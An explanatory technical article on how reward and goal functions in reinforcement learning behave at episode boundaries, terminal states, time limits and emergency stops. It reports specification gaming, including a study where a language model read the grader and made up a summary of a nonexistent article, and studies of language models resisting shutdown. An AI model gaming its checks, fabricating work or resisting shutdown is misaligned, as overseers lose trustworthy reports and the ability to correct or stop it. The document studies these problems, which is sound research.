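# Goal functions for simulated agents and how they behave at boundary conditions

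## Goal functions and boundary conditions

A goal function is a hand-written rule that scores the behaviour of a simulated agent, which acts, or learns to act, to maximise its score. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes using such a rule to train a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Random movement almost never produces a stack, so the DeepMind team added a smaller reward for lifting the first brick off the table, and measured the lift at a single point on the brick. In one version they picked the wrong point, and the arm learned to earn the lifting reward by flipping the brick over instead of lifting it. According to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article on such cases, the point was on the underside of the brick, which a flip brings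 to the top.

The height of a brick's underside is a good measure of lifting as long as the brick stays upright. Most goal functions, whether they score robot controllers, game characters, evolved creatures or software agents, assume ordinary conditions like this, such as a partly charged battery or a run that is neither starting nor ending. Problems tend to arise outside those conditions. When a run ends, a quantity reaches zero, or a number grows too large for the computer to store, the function still returns a score that nobody considered beforehand.

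### State, action and reward

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook (2018), describes a basic loop with three signals. At each time step, the agent receives the state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a single number, the reward. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and it may involve chance.

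By convention, the state must include everything about the past that affects the future (the Markov property), and a clock that the agent cannot see may break this requirement. The environment, also by convention, includes everything the agent cannot change at will, even a robot's own motors and the calculation of the reward.

An episode is one run of the simulation, from a starting state until it ends or something cuts it off. The return is the sum of rewards over the episode. Often the sum gives less weight to later rewards:

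G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the return is the plain sum of the rewards, and at γ = 0 only the next reward counts. Discounting favours reaching rewards sooner. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting also keeps the return finite in a run that never ends, since a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ). γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the run continues at the next step.

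A terminal state is one that ends the episode. To cover finite and endless runs with the same formula, the textbook treats the end as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where every step gives zero reward. University of Edinburgh course notes distinguish a terminal state, which stops the episode, from an absorbing state, which only has to lack an exit. Under this definition, an agent's score can keep changing while it is in an absorbing state. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small grid-based test worlds, includes one with a cell that switches the agent off half the time. The agent then stays in that cell until the episode runs out, losing a point at every step.

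### Reward, cost, utility and fitness

Other fields also score behaviour but use different terms. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) matches these terms roughly as follows.

| Field | Score for one step | Score for a whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | reward | return |
| Control theory, motion planning | cost (lower is better) | cost (lower is better) |
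| Utility theory | – | utility |
| Evolutionary algorithms | – | fitness |

Negating a cost gives a reward, so any problem that affects one can affect the other. A policy might produce many different runs, so its score is the average over those possible runs, called the expected return or, in utility theory, the expected utility. Fitness is defined a little more loosely and may be just the mean of a few sample runs. An evolutionary algorithm copies and varies the candidates with the highest fitness in each generation. For a walking robot, fitness might be the distance it covers before it falls.

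Below, "goal function" is the general term for all of these. Rewards given at each step add up, so the length of the episode affects the score whether or not the designer meant it to, while a fitness function can depend on the final state alone. In either case, the measured quantity is usually an easily computed proxy for what the designer wants.

### Kinds of boundary

A boundary condition for a goal function is a state or moment at the limit of what the designer had in mind. These limits occur in time, in the values of quantities, and in the range over which the simulator is valid. The term is looser here than in mathematics, where a boundary condition fixes the value of a solution at the edge of its domain.

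An episode's boundaries in time are its start and its end. Agents can exploit the start, as when simulated creatures scored on speed evolved to be tall and fall over. An episode can end through termination, which is part of the task, such as a crash, or through truncation, which is imposed from outside, such as a time limit added to keep training runs short. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* argues that the two need different treatment. If the time limit is part of the task, the agent should observe how much time remains. If the limit only helps training, the learning algorithm should estimate the reward the agent would have earned after the cut.

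Boundary values include zero, the maximum, an empty collection and a number too large for its storage. The textbook chapter gives an example with an explicit rule at zero. A robot collects empty cans, each worth a reward of 1. Its battery is either high or low, and searching on low charge may drain it completely. If that happens, someone rescues the robot, it receives a reward of -3, and the battery returns to high. A robot on low charge can also drive home and recharge, for a reward of zero.

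Whether the robot avoids running its battery flat depends on the −3 reward for needing a rescue. Suppose a search on high charge leaves the battery low half the time, and a search on low charge runs it flat half the time. Let r be the number of cans that a successful search brings in. A robot that always searches has a long-run average reward of 0.75r − 0.75 per step, while one that goes home to recharge whenever the charge is low averages about 0.67r. Above nine cans per search, always searching earns more, even though it regularly runs the battery flat. Perhaps the owner wants this, if a rescue really is no worse than losing three cans. But a designer who wrote −3 simply to mean "bad" would not expect it.

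Goal functions often have no rule for boundary conditions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures. In one, a system for repairing software earned full marks on a sorting test by making the program return an empty list, which has no items to be out of order. In another, a controller for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck produced a force so large that the stored number rolled over to zero, which was scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

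The last kind of boundary is the edge of the simulator's valid range, beyond which its equations or code no longer describe anything real. The same collection describes a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon that put every atom at the same point. The physicists' energy model had worked well for ordinary arrangements but did not rule this one out. These kinds of boundary overlap, as in the aircraft case, which involves both an extreme value and a faulty force calculation.

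### Three causes of odd behaviour

When an agent does something absurd, the goal function may be wrong, the simulator may be wrong, or the agent may not yet have learned the best policy. Scoring both the odd behaviour and the intended behaviour with the existing goal function and simulator helps distinguish these causes. If the odd behaviour scores lower, the agent failed to find a better policy. If it scores as high or higher, more training will not reliably remove it. In that case, the goal function is at fault if the odd behaviour would still score as high after any simulator errors were corrected.

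Ties, where different behaviors earn the same return, need attention because they look like bad learning. In an exercise in the textbook chapter, a robot in a maze receives a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount. After much training, it escapes no faster. The learning algorithm may be working correctly, since escaping after ten steps and escaping after ten thousand both return exactly 1. A small penalty per step, or a discount factor below 1, would give faster escapes a higher return.

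The causes can also combine. Popov and colleagues report an arm that held on to its brick instead of stacking it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before any stacking reward arrived. In the simplest of their combined rewards, a lifted brick gives 0.25 per step and a stacked one gives 1. Over an episode of 150 steps, holding on can return at most 37.5, while policies that stacked reliably returned more than 100. By the comparison above, this is a failure of learning, but the goal function contributed to it because the arm had to lose reward before it could reach the better policy. The team overcame this by adding rewards that rose smoothly as the brick approached its place.

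Lehman and colleagues put misspecified fitness functions and exploited bugs in separate groups. But Krakovna and colleagues count a simulator bug as a fault in the task specification, reasoning that the designer made a false assumption about the physics. The distinction seems worth keeping in practice, because fixing a misspecified fitness function means rewriting the score, while fixing a bug means rewriting the physics code.

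People can also blame the goal function too quickly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems might cause catastrophes, points out that a written criterion can differ from the human objective without doing any harm. For example, doubling every reward does not change the agent's choices. The difference matters if optimising the written criterion can select behaviour that violates what people required. The cause of a failure is unknown until someone has traced it to the specification, to learning or to execution.

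### Specification gaming and incompetence

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the goal function as written but defeats its purpose. When the high score relies on an error in the simulated physics or the program, the behaviour is called a simulator exploit. In 2017, Leike and colleagues still used the term "reward gaming". In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, merged several people's collections of anecdotes into a public list of about 30 examples of "specification gaming" and invited readers to send in more. She included only clear hacks and left out solutions that were merely poor. Two years later the list had about 60 entries, including a boat-racing agent that circled to collect bonuses and never finished the race. "Reward hacking" is now a common synonym, though some authors use it only for what happens during training.

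*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as an action that developers or users did not intend and that scores highly. The requirement of a high score rules out blunders. One test includes a boundary condition: a language model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The checking program looks only for an answer to every task in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. All the frontier models in the study gamed their specifications at least some of the time in most of the eight settings.

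The first condition, intention, is harder to define precisely. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped brick on a spectrum with Move 37, the AlphaGo move that surprised Go experts and proved pivotal in the game. They concede that no objective method distinguishes the two kinds of surprise; the difference depends only on what the designer wanted. Under a literal reading of the two-part definition, even the dawdling maze robot is gaming, since it earns the full point in a way nobody intended, but few people would call that a hack.

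A score can overstate or understate an agent's competence. The test worlds of Leike and colleagues have a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that reflects what the designers want. In some worlds the two differ, while in others they are identical, so a faulty reward cannot explain bad behaviour there. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models in these worlds. One world contains a shortcut over a tile that brings a punishment only when a supervisor is present, although the designers want the agent to behave the same either way. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward, where the best score was about 40, and 13.39 on the hidden function. The paper interprets this gap as gaming. But the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present, and an agent maximising the visible reward would have avoided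 the tile when supervised. At least part of the gap looks like a simple failure to maximise the visible reward, by models whose prompts left out the reward rules.

In the world with the off-switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden function, close to the maximum, for letting itself be switched off, but its written reasoning shows that it mistook the switch for an item to collect. In a world where visible and hidden scores coincide, GPT-5-mini walked into lava purely through incompetence, after misjudging which column it was in. A stronger learner can also reveal a bad goal function by settling into a loophole that a weaker one may never find.

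### The corridor

Later calculations use a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. Cell 0 is a pit, cell 10 is the goal, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either. The agent starts at cell 2 and moves one cell left or right at each step. Each step, including the last, gives a reward of −c. Reaching the goal adds 10, and reaching the pit subtracts 1. The return is the undiscounted sum of these rewards. The gridworlds of Leike and colleagues use much the same scheme, with a reward of −1 per step and 50 for reaching the goal.

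With c = 1, the direct eight-step walk to the goal returns 10 − 8 = 2, while the two-step walk to the pit returns −1 − 2 = −3, which is 5 lower. Each step in the wrong direction lowers the return by 2, because the agent needs another step to undo it. An agent that paces back and forth forever loses a point per step without limit. The best policy is therefore to walk straight to the goal, as a designer would want, and an agent that still ends up in the pit has not yet learned that policy. As c rises, the return from the goal falls four times as fast as the return from the pit.

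## Rewards that make an agent end its episode or prolong it

In the corridor, when each step costs c = 1, walking to the goal returns 5 points more than walking into the pit. With c = 2, the eight-step walk to the goal returns 10 − 16 = −6, while the two-step walk into the pit returns −1 − 4 = −5. A designer who doubled the step cost probably wanted the agent to reach the goal faster, but the best policy from cell 2 is now to walk into the pit, and further training will only make the agent do so more reliably.

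The two returns are equal at c = 11/6, or about 1.83. The switch also depends on the starting cell. From cell 3, with c = 2, reaching the goal returns −4 and reaching the pit returns −7, so the agent still heads for the goal. A designer who tests the policy only from the middle of the corridor will miss the problem.

### The zero after the end

Entering the pit gives the higher return because the step penalties stop there. Most learning code likewise assumes that no rewards or penalties follow a terminal state. Reinforcement-learning programs usually estimate the value of each state, meaning the return the agent can expect from there onwards. After a step that gives reward r and leads to state s′, the program moves its estimate for the old state towards r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of s′. If s′ is terminal, the program uses r alone, which amounts to setting V(s′) to zero.

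Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, points out that widely used libraries such as Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL set the value of terminal states to zero because zero seems uninformative. It is uninformative only if ordinary rewards average about zero. If they are mostly positive, a terminal state is worth less than continuing, so the agent learns to avoid it. If they are mostly negative, zero may be the best value available, and the agent may learn to end the episode.

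The value after an episode ends is zero because the return is the sum of rewards within the episode. Whether ending is attractive to the agent therefore depends on whether the rewards at ordinary steps are positive or negative, a sign the designer may have chosen for convenience.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a designer adds the same constant k to every reward. An episode of T steps that used to return G now returns

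G′ = G + kT

so the change favours long episodes if k is positive and short ones if k is negative. Raising c from 1 to 2 is the case k = −1, which costs the goal 8 points and the pit only 2. With k = 2 instead, each step in the original corridor would pay 1 point. The agent could then pace up and down forever and collect points without limit, so it would never finish.

The constant does not change which policy is best if all policies produce episodes of the same length, or if the task never ends. In an endless task with discounting, it adds k/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, and the agent's choices depend only on differences between values. It can still make learning harder, because the differences may be small compared with the values themselves. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states and an average reward of 1, where at γ = 0.99 the states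 have values of 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The paper proposes subtracting the average reward, which leaves values of about 1, −1 and 0. In a task that the agent can end, though, this subtraction could change the best policy, as adding any other constant could.

Adding the same offset to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in endless tasks, but can change it in tasks that can end early. Kobayashi, citing the theory of reward shaping, writes that an offset leaves the best policy unchanged, without limiting the claim to endless tasks. In one of his own experiments, a cart has to balance a double pendulum, and the episode ends if the pendulum falls. The original reward is positive and at most 10 per step. Kobayashi subtracted 10, so no step could earn more than zero. Counted in the original rewards, one learning algorithm's mean return fell from 5,500.9 to 35.6 and another's from 8,662.3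 to 35.5, which at up to 10 points per step is a handful of steps before the pendulum falls.

Under the shifted rewards, every extra step upright brings a penalty and a fall stops the penalties, so falling promptly is very likely the best policy. Both algorithms therefore probably learned to optimize the new goal function, though Kobayashi treats the result as a failure of learning caused by the handling of terminal states.

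### Compensating for the time after the end

Discounting softens the effect of the constant but does not remove it. Over T steps, k now adds

k(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = k(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

to the return, which still depends on T. In the corridor with γ = 0.99, the goal returns about 1.60 and the pit −2.98 when c = 1. When c = 2 they return −6.13 and −4.97, so the pit wins again.

The repair is to let the constant continue after the end. If the absorbing state also pays k at every step, entering it is worth k/(1 − γ), and this value reaches the return with weight γᵀ. The two parts add up to

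k(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) + γᵀk/(1 − γ) = k/(1 − γ)

for every T. With k = −1, entering the absorbing state is worth −100. The goal then returns −98.40 and the pit −102.98, each exactly 100 less than at c = 1, and the goal is better by the same 4.58 as before. The first payment falls due one step after the last ordinary reward, so a program that adds the lump sum to the last reward has to multiply it by γ.

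Without discounting, the lump sum would be infinite. If episodes are limited to H steps, a designer can instead give the agent a reward of k for each unused step, so that the agent receives kH in total in every episode.

Compensation restores the ranking that the goal function gave before someone added the constant, but it doesn't show whether that ranking was right. If each step really costs the owner 2 points in fuel and losing the robot in the pit costs only 1, the short walk is the better choice and compensating for the constant would be a mistake.

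### Proofs about seeking and avoiding death

The corridor mixes one large positive reward with small negative ones, so the best policy depends on the numbers. When all rewards have the same sign, that sign alone can determine whether the best policy ends the episode or prolongs it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proved this for an idealised agent that knows the exact probabilities of everything its environment might do and always picks the action with the highest expected discounted return.

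At each step the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward. Martin and his co-authors define death as receiving no further observations or rewards. In their model, the probabilities of the possible next observations and rewards may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of dying at that step. They prove that the agent values this kind of death exactly as much as entering an absorbing state with reward zero, so the model implicitly assigns death a reward of zero.

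Two theorems follow. If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If rewards are bounded and always negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. Both proofs rely on death having value 0, while the alternatives have positive value in the first case and negative value in the second. They assume that in every situation at least one action has a nonzero value, which rules out a tie between living and dying. The theorems cover only certain death, so an agent with positive rewards may still accept a substantial risk of dying for a large enough reward.

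Subtracting 1 from rewards that lie between 0 and 1 turns an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. The same subtraction would not change the behavior of an agent that cannot die.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that has to learn what its environment is like, never observes its own death, so it treats each danger it survives as evidence that there was no danger. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the risk of dying on the course it actually takes shrinks towards zero, whatever the true risk. It can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. So even an agent whose rewards make death the worst outcome may grow careless about a hazard it has survived by luck.

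Martin and his co-authors tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They concede that an agent trying to destroy itself would also be dangerous. They also warn that no computer can run the agents in their proofs exactly, and that real agents may behave differently.

### The wolf that ran into a rock

A game with AI wolves that went viral on the Chinese web looks at first like a real case of the second theorem. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter based on a Chinese news article, describes the rewards. A wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 point for running into a rock, which killed it, and lost 0.1 points for every second it took. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolves were getting worse at hunting and had started running into the rock regularly.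 Many readers saw their own exhaustion with work in the wolves' behavior.

Suppose a chase always lasts 20 seconds and ends in a catch with probability p, giving an expected return of 10p − 2. If the rock is close by, hitting it returns about −1. The chase is better only when p exceeds 10%, so a wolf that rarely catches anything gets a higher return by hitting the rock immediately. For a chase of L seconds, the threshold is L/100 − 0.1. A chase of under ten seconds is therefore worth trying however poor the odds, while a one-minute chase is worth trying only if the chance of a catch exceeds 50%.

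One of the designers, known as Sdust, said in a video that the main problem was too little training, and that the wolf eventually learned to catch sheep when they trained it for longer. A skilled wolf that catches its sheep in 20 seconds gets a return of 8, far more than it gets from the rock, so the intended behaviour already scored highest under the goal function. By the comparison in the previous section, this was a failure of learning, unlike the corridor with c = 2, where longer training would not help.

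The goal function still made learning unnecessarily hard. While the wolf was a poor hunter, the rock was its best option, and a wolf that dies at the rock gets no practice at hunting. A rock penalty of 10 would have made dying there worse than any chase shorter than 100 seconds, without changing what a skilled wolf should do. The evidence is a designer's informal account, with no learning curves, but the case resembles the robot arm that did not let go of its brick. In both, the agent had to go through a period of lower returns before it could find the better policy.

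### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

The designers of the wolf game chose the sign of each reward openly, but in adversarial imitation learning the sign can come in unnoticed through a formula. The agent learns from recordings of an expert. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action in a given state came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent's reward increases with D. Two common formulas for the reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

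Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much the reward's sign contributes by itself in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. They replaced the trained discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5, so the first formula gave the same positive reward at every step and carried no information about the expert. They trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it gets into a bad pose. It reached a score of around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a benchmark may therefore be due in large part to a constant reward for staying upright.

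The same formula failed on tasks that the agent should finish. Kostrikov and his co-authors gave a simulated robot arm 600 human demonstrations of reaching for a block or pushing one block next to another. The arm did not learn to imitate the demonstrations at all with the positive reward and the usual zero at the end.

In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) work out when an agent will prefer looping to finishing its episode. If a perfect discriminator gives a reward of R for the expert's action and 0 for any other, an agent one step from the goal can either take the expert's last action and collect R once, or alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one, for a discounted return of γR/(1 − γ²). Looping has the higher return when γ exceeds about 0.618, and at the common setting γ = 0.99 its return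 is about 50 times that of finishing. They call the tendency to prolong the episode survival bias, and the opposite tendency, which negative rewards produce, termination bias.

Kostrikov and his co-authors let the discriminator score the absorbing state as well. A flag in the state description marks the episode as over, and the agent receives a learned reward for being there. If the expert regularly finishes the task, the discriminator rates the absorbing state as expert-like, and the agent gets a high reward for reaching it. This is the compensation derived above, with a learned number in place of k. In practice, training was much more stable when they added the absorbing state to the training data and let the algorithm learn its value than when they used the closed formula γr/(1 − γ), where r is the learned reward. With the learned reward, the arm quickly learned the task.

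However, a single absorbing state cannot distinguish different endings. Jena and colleagues tested this in five small gridworlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door first, but opening the blue one always ends the episode. In DistShift, touching lava ends it. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded over 20 runs for each of three random seeds.

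| Reward per step | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant positive | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D, negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant negative | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for ending | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

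Agents with positive rewards stayed in the world until the time limit. A constant negative reward was enough to solve Empty perfectly, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode early. The learned reward for ending did worst in GoToDoor, where it scored 26%, about what an agent would score by opening a door at random. Jena and his co-authors wrote their own version of that method, which learns only from fresh experience, so the figures may understate the original's performance.

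The formula in the last row did best. It is positive when D is above one half and negative when D is below, so a wrong action in a loop cancels the gain from a right one. But Kostrikov and colleagues report trouble with the same formula in tasks where the agent should survive. Although the formula can produce both signs, its rewards do not necessarily average zero. Early in training, the discriminator easily identifies the clumsy agent, so D is low, nearly all rewards are negative, and the agent learns to end its episodes early. The two findings are compatible because the gridworlds contain no survival tasks.

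### Emergency stops and collisions

With robots, the program may record the end of an episode when the task itself has not ended. An engineer can then change the agent's behaviour by redefining what counts as terminal, without changing the reward.

Kobayashi trained a robot made of five motorised joints, hanging from a bar, to swing with all its joints in step. Its reward was always negative, and the episode ended in failure if a motor drew more than 1 ampere. The usual method assigns a value of zero after termination, which was better than continuing to collect negative rewards, so the robot learned to overload its motors as fast as possible. When Kobayashi instead let the algorithm value the state after an overload like any other, the robot still overloaded its motors, because the reward did not depend on current. His own method deducts an extra amount from the estimated value at each termination,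 and deducts less if the robot's situation has become steady. In three runs per method, only this version learned to swing properly. The method assumes that endings are usually bad, and Kobayashi accepts that an agent may keep exploring for a while after it has succeeded.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) give a cleaner demonstration in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. They fine-tuned a partly competent policy for a simulated lunar lander under a simulated supervisor who could press an emergency stop. Each stop normally subtracts 1 point from the lander's score, and a second part of the score keeps the lander close to its original policy. As a check, they removed the penalty for stops, which should have left the policy unchanged. But when the program treated each stop as a termination, the lander still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. The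 lander lost all the reward it would have collected after a stop, and this loss outweighed the rest of the score. The fix was to treat the stop as truncation and keep counting the estimated value of the next state.

In one setting of the same experiments, the supervisor intervened only when the lander descended too fast near the ground. An agent whose only reward was −1 for each intervention learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. Landing gently and hovering both scored zero, so the agent had no incentive to land. Pronovost and colleagues broke the tie by rewarding similarity to the original policy, which tried to land.

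In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast around a track. After a crash, a separate controller backs the car away from the wall, and driving resumes within seconds. The reward already penalizes hitting things at speed, but standard training code also treats the crash as the end of the episode, so it discards all the reward the car would earn after recovering. *ReBound* calls this loss a hidden collision penalty. It is larger when the car recovers faster, because a quick recovery leaves more future reward to discard.

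Honda and his co-authors count the crash and the recovery as a single long step and discount later rewards by the time the recovery took. On a simulated copy of their laboratory track, cars trained this way had an average return of 139.7 and crashed in 3% of test runs. Cars trained with terminal crashes averaged 52.9 and crashed in 70%, despite the heavier penalty. Honda and his co-authors found that this was probably because the true value drops so sharply just before a terminal crash that the network smooths out the drop and misjudges the states where accuracy matters most. When the program treated recovery as instantaneous, the cars drove recklessly and crashed in every test run.

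The new method also needed to subtract the average reward, as Naik and colleagues recommend. Without that step, it averaged only 47.4. When crashes no longer end the task, it continues indefinitely, and large constants in the estimated values obscure the differences between states. On the real track, the full method averaged 2.00 metres per second and the terminal version 1.36, with one training run each. With a different learning algorithm, Honda and colleagues saw gains on two simulated courses and a loss on the third.

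### Agents neutral about episode length

All of these remedies change the value of ending an episode. The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposes building agents that have no preference about how long an episode lasts. He is concerned with shutdown by people, which an agent might try to prevent or cause.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out the theorem behind the proposal. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares only about the results of interfering with the shutdown button. Under these assumptions, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. It will leave the button alone only if it is exactly indifferent between the two outcomes. In the corridor, the agent is indifferent between pit and goal at c =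 11/6, and the smallest change to any reward ends that indifference.

Thornley proposes giving the agent preferences only between episodes of the same length. The agent chooses at random between a short episode and a long one, and still does so if one of them becomes much better. An ordinary goal function cannot express this because it assigns each episode a number, so improving one of two equally valued episodes would make the agent prefer it.

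When an episode's length is uncertain, a neutral agent should compare its options separately for each possible length and ignore how likely each length is. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that allows shutdown makes 1 paperclip if the episode ends early, which is 90% likely, and 3 if it ends late. Resisting reduces these numbers to 0 and 2 but makes a late end 90% likely. An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists, because it can expect 1.8 by resisting and only 1.2 by allowing shutdown. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because that produces one more paperclip at either length.

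Thornley trains such agents over a series of episodes and lowers the reward whenever they repeat an episode length they have already chosen. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose the length at random. When he and several co-authors tried this on simple agents in gridworlds, the agents learned to vary the length at random and still pursued their goal effectively at each length. A gridworld agent has few ways to interfere with its own shutdown, so these tests are better evidence for the training method than for the argument about shutdown.

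Thorstad's main objection is that solutions of this type impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance. He argues that people should first establish whether resistance to shutdown is serious enough to justify it, and he considers the existing evidence thin. In the most thorough study he discusses, three of thirteen language models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time while working through a list of maths problems. A plain instruction to comply cut this to 2% or less in two of them, but the third still resisted 72% of the time. Other researchers later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. None of these tasks involved serious harm, so the study doesn't show how an agent would behave when much more was at stake.

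Thornley describes situations in which a neutral agent could still interfere with shutdown. It might build a factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient. It might also take surviving a shutdown attempt as evidence of its own power, and so expect to achieve more in a long episode after resisting than in an equally long one after complying. Comparing episodes of equal length would then no longer favour compliance. He expects such cases to be rare or easy to spot.

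A more basic difficulty in most simulated tasks is that the designer often wants the agent to prefer some endings to others. If falling into the pit and reaching the goal both count as shutdown, a neutral agent in the corridor will choose at random between the two-step walk and the eight-step one. To keep it out of the pit, the designer would have to let the episode continue after a fall, so that the agent can compare falling with reaching the goal over episodes of equal length.

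## Time limits and discounting

Suppose someone trains an agent in the corridor with c = 1 and, to keep training runs short, stops every episode after five steps. The goal is eight steps away, so no episode reaches it. Walking straight into the pit returns −3, and anything else returns −5. If the learning program treats the fifth step as the end of the task, the best policy is to walk into the pit. If the program instead adds the value of the cell where the agent stopped, an agent walking towards the goal stops in cell 7, whose value is 10 − 3 = 7, so the total is −5 + 7 = 2, the same as without the limit.

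The right way to handle a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task or only used in training. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) explains how to handle both cases.

### Deadlines the agent cannot see

When the deadline is part of the task, the time remaining is part of the state, because it affects what the agent can still achieve. To an agent without a clock, episodes seem to end at random, and the apparent risk of an episode ending in a given place depends on the agent's own behaviour. For example, if the agent stays in its starting place for all T steps, one in T of its visits there ends the episode, but if it always leaves at once, no episode ends there.

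Pardo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task they call the Last Moment. The agent starts in state A, where it can wait for no reward or jump to state B for 1 point. State B has no exit and costs 1 point per step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump, for a return of 1. An agent with no clock can't do this. With three or more steps, the best it can manage is to stay in A forever and collect nothing. (With exactly two steps, jumping on a coin flip does slightly better, averaging 0.25.)

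Their second example is a gridworld with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. Each move costs 1 point, standing still is free, and the episode ends after three steps or at a goal. The agent starts in a random cell and learns with γ = 0.99. Next to the goals, an agent without a clock correctly learns values of 49 and 19. In cells further away, a third of its steps are the last of the episode, so its estimate settles at

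V(s) = ⅔(−1 + γV(s′)) − ⅓

where s′ is the best neighbouring cell. This gives about 31 for a cell two moves from the larger goal, 20 for three moves and 12 for four. But an agent four moves away cannot arrive in three steps, so the best it can really do is stand still for zero. Instead it sets off, pays 3 points and never gets there. The best policy in this gridworld doesn't even need a clock, since the distance to the goals is enough to decide whether to move. The error comes entirely from learning, because the program averages updates made at the time limit with updates made before it.

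The remedy is to include the time remaining in the state. Let y be the target towards which the program moves its estimate, and n the number of steps left before the current one. Then

y = r, if the episode ends for any reason, including the time limit
y = r + γV(s′, n − 1), otherwise

With this change, the gridworld agent walks to a goal when it has time and otherwise stays put. A clock also lets an agent take more risks as the deadline approaches. In another of the paper's tasks, a car stuck in a queue can wait, which moves it forward half the time, or overtake, which moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. Only reaching the exit earns a reward. One slot from the exit, waiting is almost sure to work if plenty of time remains, but overtaking is clearly better on the last step, and the agent learned to switch from one to the other as time ran out.

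A simulated one-legged hopper, given a clock and a limit of 300 time steps, learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". The dive gains some distance, and the hopper falls only after scoring has stopped. This works well if the task ends at 300 steps, but it is a failure if the hopper should keep going, and better training would only make the dive more effective.

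### Carrying value past the cut-off

If the limit exists only for training, the agent should not see a clock. The program should instead carry the estimated future value past the cut-off:

y = r, if the task itself has ended
y = r + γV(s′), otherwise, including at a time limit

Pardo et al. call this partial-episode bootstrapping. Bootstrapping means updating one estimate from another. In the two-goal gridworld, the method produced an agent that always heads for the 50-point goal, which is the best policy without a deadline. A hopper trained this way on 200-step episodes hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time.

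The correction also helped explain a puzzling result about replay buffers, which store past experience for reuse. Earlier researchers had found that a large buffer could badly slow learning in a certain gridworld. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the effect, but when they carried value past the time limit, buffer size made almost no difference. Their explanation is that the states in which time runs out change as the agent improves, so old records of "endings" become misleading.

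The method works only if the estimate at the cut-off is reliable. In the five-step corridor, cell 7 is worth 7 points, but an agent that always starts at cell 2 never gets past cell 7, so it never learns this value. Starting some episodes closer to the goal would fix this, and Pardo and colleagues likewise recommend varying the starting states.

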